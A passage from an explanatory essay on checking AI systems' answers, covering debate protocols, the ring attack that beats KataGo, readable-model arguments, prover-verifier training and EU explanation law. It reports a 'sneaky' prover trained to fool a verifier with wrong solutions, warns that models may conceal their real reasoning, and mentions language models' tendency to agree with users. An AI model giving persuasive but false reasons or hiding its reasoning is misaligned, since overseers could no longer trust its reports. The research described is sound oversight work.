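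*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) offers a partial solution. One system, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, estimates how likely each is to be true and no longer has to find the false one. The prover can then dispute an estimate as too high or too low, and the debate continues. For the 600-digit number, the estimator could give each half a 50% chance of containing no factor. To show that either estimate is wrong, the prover would have to locate the factor, which it can't do any better than the estimator can.

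The researchers prove that, under certain conditions, an honest system can now win without far more computing power than its opponent. One condition is that the conclusion must be stable, meaning it doesn't depend on tiny changes in the estimates. If the prover had split the possible factors into 1,000 equally likely groups, the estimator would give each group a 99.9% chance of containing no factor, compared with 100% if the number really were prime. The answer would then depend on differences of a tenth of a percentage point, which no human judge could reliably assess.

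A long mathematical proof is usually unstable in this sense, because a single false step can invalidate everything after it. Debate is therefore a poor fit for the arguments that Lean handles best. It is more promising for conclusions that rest on many separate pieces of evidence, such as a medical diagnosis, where one mistaken detail rarely changes the answer. The guarantee is a mathematical result about idealised systems, though, and doesn't show that people would judge such debates well.

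### Advice from honest and dishonest experts

In 2023, volunteers on the forum LessWrong began to test a related problem with people, in a game called deception chess. A weak player faces an opponent who would normally win, and gets advice from three much stronger players. One adviser is honest, and the other two try to make the player lose without being found out. The player doesn't know which adviser is honest. The advisers can explain their suggestions and criticise each other's, so the player has to judge arguments about positions that only the advisers understand.

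The volunteers played too few games to estimate how often deception succeeds, but the design shows difficulties that the theory of debate leaves out. The player can't go with the majority, because the dishonest advisers outnumber the honest one. Some mistakes in chess also matter much more than others, so a dishonest adviser can build trust by recommending thirty good moves and then lose the game with one bad recommendation. The honest adviser has to notice the bad move and explain what is wrong with it before the player's time runs out, and the player may not understand the explanation.

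Playing out the disputed line would help, as it does in debate, but a weak player may not recognise a lost position at the end of it. The player could ask the advisers to continue until someone wins a piece, which works for a short combination but not for a slow positional mistake. The player could also give up on the arguments and trust the adviser who has been right so far, but a patient liar would try to build that kind of track record.

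### A superhuman record and a simple trap

The Go programs that followed AlphaGo, including KataGo and Leela Zero, had one of the most impressive track records in AI and were stronger than any professional. In November 2022, Wang and colleagues announced that they had trained another program solely to beat KataGo. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* reports that this program won 72% of its games using 600 visits per move, while KataGo used ten million. A later version won 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman strength. Novices can beat the attacking program, so it isn't good at Go in general.

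Its method is simple enough for a person to copy. In Go, a player captures a group of stones by filling all its liberties, which are the empty points next to it. The attacker first makes a small living group inside the opponent's territory and lets the opponent surround it with a ring of stones. The attacker then loosely surrounds the ring and starts to fill its liberties. KataGo doesn't defend the ring, and its estimated chance of winning typically stays above 99% until a move or two before the ring is captured. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, learned the method and beat KataGo without a computer's help during the game.

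David Wu, who wrote KataGo, has a likely explanation. In KataGo's network, each point on the board passes information only to its neighbours at each layer. To count a group's liberties, the network could keep a running total, adding each stone's liberties as the total passes from one stone to the next. This works for a chain of stones or a branching shape. But when the stones form a large ring, the total can keep going round and include the same liberties many times, so the group appears much safer than it is. In test positions, the error usually disappeared when Wu broke the ring, even if the stones inside were still surrounded. Wu was more than 70% confident in the general account.

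KataGo's record hadn't revealed the weakness because large rings of this kind probably arise in fewer than one in a thousand normal games. A thousand games without a failure would only suggest, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 0.3% in games of the same kind. That estimate doesn't apply to games against an opponent who looks for failures. KataGo could still be beaten when it searched more, because even at ten million visits it relied on the same network to evaluate the positions at the end of each line.

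Consulting a second program would have given false reassurance. Wu found that Leela Zero and two other programs also badly misjudged such positions. The program trained against KataGo won only 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, but it had never trained against either, and Pelrine also beat Leela Zero by hand. These programs came from different teams but had learned in much the same way, so they shared a weakness. By contrast, the checkers that accepted the Riemann proof apply the same fixed rules through separately written code, and two of them have been proved sound.

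KataGo's developers then tried to repair the flaw by starting a few tenths of a percent of its training games from positions that already contained rings. Its judgements of many such positions improved greatly within two months. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence and two others by training a new attacker against each improved program. The second defence alternated for nine rounds between training new attackers and training KataGo to resist them. The third replaced the network with a vision transformer, in which distant points on the board can exchange information directly.

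| Program | Games won by an attacker trained against it |
|---|---|
| KataGo before any defence | 97% |
| KataGo with added ring positions in training | 91% |
| KataGo after nine rounds against new attackers | 81% |
| A program with a vision transformer | 78% |

The programs used different amounts of search, so the exact differences matter less than the fact that every defence failed. Some defences did stop the attacks that researchers already knew about, but most of the new attacks that worked reliably were again variations on the ring. The transformer's defeat suggests that passing messages between neighbours can't be the whole cause of the problem, although it may well explain KataGo's original mistake. A program can pass every test based on past failures and still lose to a new opponent who studies it.

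A track record is good evidence when future cases resemble past ones, people can see whether each answer was right, and nobody is choosing cases to make the system fail. A route planner's record on ordinary weekday mornings might meet these conditions. Even a perfect record can mislead when the cases are too easy. The standard formula for estimating how many primes there are up to a given number has been too high in every case anyone has checked. But John Littlewood proved in 1914 that it must sometimes be too low, and mathematicians now expect this to happen first near a number with 317 digits.

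## Deciding what to require of the system and its developer

Before an organisation relies on an AI system whose answers nobody can fully explain, someone has to decide what its developer must supply. Some researchers would insist on a simpler system that people can understand. Others would accept the system without an explanation if it does well in careful tests, or would train it to give reasoning that people can check. European law also sets requirements, although two of the three most relevant articles of the EU's AI Act don't apply yet.

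### Readable models or good test results

Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that developers use unreadable models far more often than they need to. One example is COMPAS, a commercial program that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. It uses more than 130 pieces of information, but on data from Broward County, Florida, a model with three short rules about age, sex and earlier offences was about as accurate. A longer form is also more likely to contain a mistake. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, the chance of at least one error is 73% on a form with 130 entries and 3% on a form with three.

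Rudin also objects to adding a second, simpler model to explain the first. If the two agree 90% of the time, the explanation is wrong in 10% of cases, and even a simpler model that always agrees with the first may use different information. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS's scores and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. In Rudin's view this didn't follow, because age and criminal history correlate with race, and COMPAS may use only those.

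Rudin suggests two rules. The stricter one would ban a black box for certain high-stakes decisions whenever a readable model performs equally well. The weaker one would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate readable methods are on the same task.

The weaker rule suits search programs better. Most of Rudin's evidence comes from tables of meaningful data such as age and number of arrests, where different methods often perform about equally well. Nobody has a readable set of rules that plays chess as well as Stockfish. A planner with a readable, one-page heuristic may also still examine a million routes. But if the developer had to report how much longer the routes become with the readable heuristic, the buyer could decide whether the unreadable one was worth having.

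The philosopher Alex John London took nearly the opposite view in a 2019 article on medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and London argues that they should likewise judge an AI system by careful tests of its results. His argument is hard to dispute when a patient is choosing between a readable system and one that saves more lives. It works less well for someone who wants to contest a decision, because a system's average accuracy can't show whether one person's file contained a mistake. Tests can also miss a weakness that rarely comes up, as they did with KataGo.

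Boris Babic and Glenn Cohen take a position somewhere between these two. According to Nicholson Price's 2025 review of their article in Jotwell, they call after-the-fact explanations "insincere" because these give plausible reasons that aren't guaranteed to be the real ones. Suppose a law school's program rejects an applicant, and a second program, used to explain the decision, attributes it to her test score. She may spend a year improving her score even though the first program rejected her for another reason. Applicants who compare their letters may also find that the school seems to have applied a different rule to each of them. Babic and Cohen would require readable models where fair procedure or democratic freedom is at stake. Elsewhere, perhaps in much of medicine, they would accept a model that people can't understand if it performs better.

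Their objection is decisive against an invented process explanation, but it has much less force against an answer explanation that the reader can check.

### Training a system to show work that others can check

OpenAI has tried to train a model to write checkable explanations of this kind. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) used a large model, the prover, to solve school mathematics problems and a much smaller one, the verifier, to judge the solutions. The training took place in rounds.

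1. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.
2. The prover practises two roles. In the "helpful" role, it earns rewards for correct solutions that the verifier finds convincing. In the "sneaky" role, it earns them for convincing solutions that are wrong.
3. The researchers add the new solutions to the verifier's training examples, so the same trick is less likely to work again.

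They also paid people to judge solutions, with 45 seconds for each. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) reports that people made nearly twice as many errors when the prover had been trained only to get the right answer as they did with less heavily trained models. After prover-verifier training, people judged the helpful prover's solutions about as well as the starting model's. But the prover gained only half as much accuracy as it would have from training on correctness alone. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, give the figures as 60% of problems solved with prover-verifier training and 80% with training on correctness alone.

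Kirchner and colleagues distinguish this from explaining how the prover reasoned. A solution can be easy to check even if the prover reached its answer in some other way, so the method produces explanations of answers. It also needs training problems with known answers, and the experiment used only one set of fairly easy problems.

Kim and Lee avoided most of the loss in accuracy by dividing the work. They trained one model to solve the problems and another to rewrite its solutions so that a verifier could check them. The solver was right 57.0% of the time and the rewritten solutions were right 56.9% of the time, compared with 22.3% for a single model trained to do both. All the models were small, and the single model may have done worse partly because it had no room to think before writing its proof. Kim and Lee didn't test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check. They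 call the rewriting model "faithful", but they mean only that it keeps the solver's final answer, even if it replaces every step of the reasoning.

An accurate model can also write reasoning that weaker models can use. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, gave two weak models the opening parts of reasoning by 12 open models and measured how often the weak models could then finish the problem. Kimi-K2-Thinking, one of the three most accurate of the 12, came first on this measure, while GPT-OSS-120B, the most accurate, came second to last. Across all 12 models, accuracy and usefulness had a weak negative correlation (−0.39). A buyer can therefore reasonably ask for both accuracy and usable reasoning, and compare products on each.

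Researchers now also train better checkers for mathematics. *LeanPRM* (2026) uses Lean to label proof steps as correct or incorrect, then trains a model on those labels to judge proofs written in ordinary language. On olympiad-level problems, that model picked out correct proofs more often than chance, while one trained on an older set of labels barely did. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) instead rewrites a proof in a form that a verifier can check more easily.

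### What European law asks for

The clearest ruling so far came in February 2025 from the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union. It concerned what the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to when they are refused a contract because of an automated credit assessment. An Austrian mobile operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the company Dun & Bradstreet Austria found her credit insufficient. Dun & Bradstreet Austria had sent her information suggesting that her credit was very good, and it cited trade secrets when she asked for more. According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how.

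This in effect requires a process explanation that is both faithful and intelligible. The Court held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step is enough, because neither is concise enough to understand. It also held that complexity doesn't excuse a company from explaining. If the explanation would reveal trade secrets, the company must give the material to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see.

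Developers of search systems could often meet this standard with a general description, such as "The program compared repayment plans using your income and payment history, scored them with a network trained on past customers, and chose the one it had examined most." That might be faithful, short and clear, but it leaves out why the network scored this customer badly. To explain that, the Court suggested telling people how much a change in their data would have changed the result. Rudin doubts that this is enough. A statement such as "You would have qualified with $1,000 less debt" does not account for facts outside the database, such as a new job, and the smallest change that would help may differ from person to person.

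The EU's AI Act adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 13 requires developers to make these systems transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret their output and use it appropriately. Article 14 requires that people can oversee the system, which includes understanding its limits, not relying on it too much, and overriding it. Article 86, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 9 (Art. 72 — 94)*, lets people demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of a decision if that decision is based on the system's output and significantly affects them in a way they consider harmful. Unlike the GDPR right in the Austrian case, this right applies even if the decision isn't fully automated.

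The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed much of this. According to the law firm Cooley, the rules that include Articles 13 and 14 now apply from 2 December 2027 for the fields named in the Act's Annex III, such as employment, education and credit, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The rules don't cover a type of system already lawfully on the market by the relevant date unless its design changes significantly. Article 86 isn't in the postponed part, so under the amended *Article 113* it has applied since 2 August 2026. Its practical effect before December 2027 is unclear, because the rules for classing a system as high-risk are among those postponed.

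None of these texts was written with search programs in mind, so the table below is an interpretation and not settled law.

| Requirement | Search log | Contrastive answer | Prose rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 2025 ruling | Not by itself, because it is too long to understand | Possibly, if it shows how different personal data would have changed the result | Only if it describes what the system actually did |
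| Article 13 | Only with tools for interpreting it | Helps, together with information about the system's limits | Only with evidence of how reliable such rationales are |
| Article 14 | Helps a trained overseer investigate | Helps an overseer decide whether to override | May encourage too much reliance |
| Article 86 | No | Covers an element of the decision but not the system's role | Yes, if it is accurate and includes the system's role |

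A developer whose tools can answer only questions like "Why this repayment plan rather than that one?" may still fall short of the ruling. That question compares two answers, while the Court's example compares two versions of the customer's data.

### A procedure for overseers

The procedure below is a synthesis of the evidence in the earlier sections. No regulator or standards body has adopted it.

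1. **Label every explanation.** The developer marks each one as process, answer or reconstruction. A reconstruction is an account, made afterwards, of how the system might have reached its answer. Anyone who uses the label "process" must name the evidence for it, such as a log or an experiment on the network.
2. **Keep the search log.** It should record the program's version and settings, the moves or plans it considered, how much effort each received, which ones it discarded by a rule of thumb, and why the search stopped.
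3. **Let users pose foils.** The reply should state whether the original search had examined the user's alternative or whether the program worked it out only after the question.
4. **Test explanations on new cases.** People should predict the system's answers with and without the explanation, including in unusual cases where a rival explanation predicts something else. For a process explanation, researchers should also change the supposed cause and see whether the answer changes, as they have done to test language models' reports about themselves.
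5. **Require an independent check when there is no intelligible process explanation.** Depending on the question, this might be a proof checker, a debate between two systems, a trial or a second method that doesn't share the first one's weaknesses.
6. **Limit use when there is neither an explanation nor a check.** The organisation can confine the system to decisions that are cheap to reverse, or treat its answers as ideas that somebody must justify on other grounds.

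The labels also apply to explanations that correct the user's facts, as in model reconciliation. For example, "The corridor is closed" is an answer explanation unless the log shows that the planner rejected the corridor for that reason.

### What the demands cost

Labels are easy to add, but they make a product look worse. Most fluent explanations from today's language models would have to be labeled "reconstruction", so developers have a motive to use the label "process" too freely. An auditor can pick a few explanations at random and ask for the evidence behind their labels.

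Complete logs quickly become impractical. A chess program that searches 70 million positions a second, recorded at ten bytes each, fills 42 gigabytes in one minute. A developer can instead keep a summary and whatever is needed to rerun the search, although a search that runs on many processors at once may not be exactly reproducible. Logs can also contain personal data and trade secrets. The Court's solution, which is to show such material only to a regulator or court, seems workable here too.

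Each foil requires a new search, and people who can ask unlimited questions may learn how to game the system. Rudin responds to the second worry that a well-designed score should be hard to improve without improving what it measures. Raising a credit score, for example, should mean becoming more creditworthy. That is a good aim for a credit score, but a fraud detector may need limits on who can ask questions and how often.

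Limiting a system's use can do harm that is easy to overlook. If an unexplained treatment planner really is better than doctors, patients miss out on better treatment for as long as it stays out of use. The fifth and sixth steps therefore work best when the organisation starts the independent check early instead of waiting for an explanation that may never come.

The most serious problem with demanding reasons is that the system may give pleasing but false ones. Kirchner and colleagues saw this when they rewarded the prover only for convincing the verifier, whether or not its solution was correct. The prover learned to convince the verifier with wrong solutions, and in many rounds its accuracy fell below 20%. Retraining the verifier on those solutions usually made it harder to fool, and some verifiers eventually withstood a full round, but human users don't get such retraining. Herrewijnen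 and colleagues note that language models tend to agree with the people they talk to, which makes their explanations more persuasive to anyone who already expects a certain reason.

An overseer can reduce this pressure. Developers shouldn't train explanations on users' satisfaction ratings, and people who ask for a reason shouldn't first reveal which one they expect. Overseers must also accept "No intelligible process explanation is available" as a reply. If that reply automatically rules a product out, developers will give some explanation anyway.

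Kirchner and colleagues warn of another risk, that a model whose reasoning is trained to look good may learn to conceal what it is really doing. They suggest letting the model reason freely and training a second model to write the justification, an approach Kim and Lee later used. The justification is then at best an explanation of the answer that people can check, and anything it adds about how the first model thought is a reconstruction.

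### A delivery schedule

Suppose a firm's planning software assigns 40 vans to a day's deliveries. A mistake usually wastes some fuel or requires an apology, and a program can quickly check whether the schedule meets all 200 stated requirements, such as delivery times and weight limits. So the manager can send the vans out without an explanation of how the software found the schedule. If the software has also proved that no schedule could take less than 97 hours of driving, and this one takes 100, a better schedule could save at most three hours.

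The program can't tell whether the requirements are right, so a person should compare some of them with the customers' orders. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) analyses random checks of this kind. If one of the 200 entries is wrong, checking 20 at random finds it 10% of the time. If ten are wrong, the chance of finding at least one is about two thirds. Extra checks can also do harm, because people make mistakes. A reviewer who handles each check correctly 98% of the time, and rejects the schedule at the first apparent error, would reject a third of good schedules after 20 checks.

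The log becomes useful when the manager decides whether to keep the planner for another year, because the manager can see patterns in it, such as the planner always discarding the motorway. If the firm also uses the system to assign work based on individual drivers' behaviour, the Act's rules on employment probably apply, and a driver could ask for an explanation under Article 86.

### A treatment plan

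Suppose a hospital wants a program that searches through possible sequences of cancer drugs, using a network to predict how the patient will respond. A mistake could kill someone, and nobody can check an individual recommendation by its outcome, because the same patient can't also try the other sequences.

Some parts are still easy to check. A program can compare every dose with the safe limit and every drug with the patient's allergies. A doctor who asks why the plan doesn't start with drug B might be told that the network predicted a lower chance of remission for plans that do. This is a faithful process explanation if it matches the log, but it doesn't explain why the network made that prediction. If nobody can explain the prediction, the fifth step applies and the hospital needs a trial.

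Trials are expensive. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the remission rate from 70% to 75%, researchers need about 1,250 patients in each of two groups. The result covers patients like those in the trial and the version of the program tested. Before paying for a trial, the hospital could apply Rudin's weaker rule and ask how well a readable scoring system does on past patients. If it does nearly as well as the program, doctors could see which facts about the patient it leaves out and allow for them.

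A language model could set out the evidence for and against each option and leave the decision to the doctor, as Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest for diagnosis. Until there is a trial, the hospital should use the program only in research, or to suggest treatments that a doctor would be willing to prescribe without it. The patient can't count on Article 86 for an explanation, because it covers only the systems listed in Annex III, and a program like this would normally come under the rules for medical devices.

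### A machine-checked theorem

A theorem with a proof in Lean needs the least explanation from the system that found it. Once experts have read the formal statement and independent checkers have accepted the proof, the search log is useful only to researchers who want to learn how the system works.

Foils are still useful for understanding. A mathematician can drop one of the theorem's assumptions and ask for an example where the conclusion fails, to see what the assumption was for. If the system also supplies a readable account of the proof, that account should be labeled "reconstruction" until somebody has compared it with the code.

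Errors can do more harm when people rely on the theorem. Suppose engineers prove that a railway's signalling program never lets two trains onto the same stretch of track. The checkers can confirm the whole proof, but it assumes that the sensors correctly report where the trains are. The railway should spend its effort on testing the sensors, since a fuller explanation of the proof wouldn't reveal a broken sensor.
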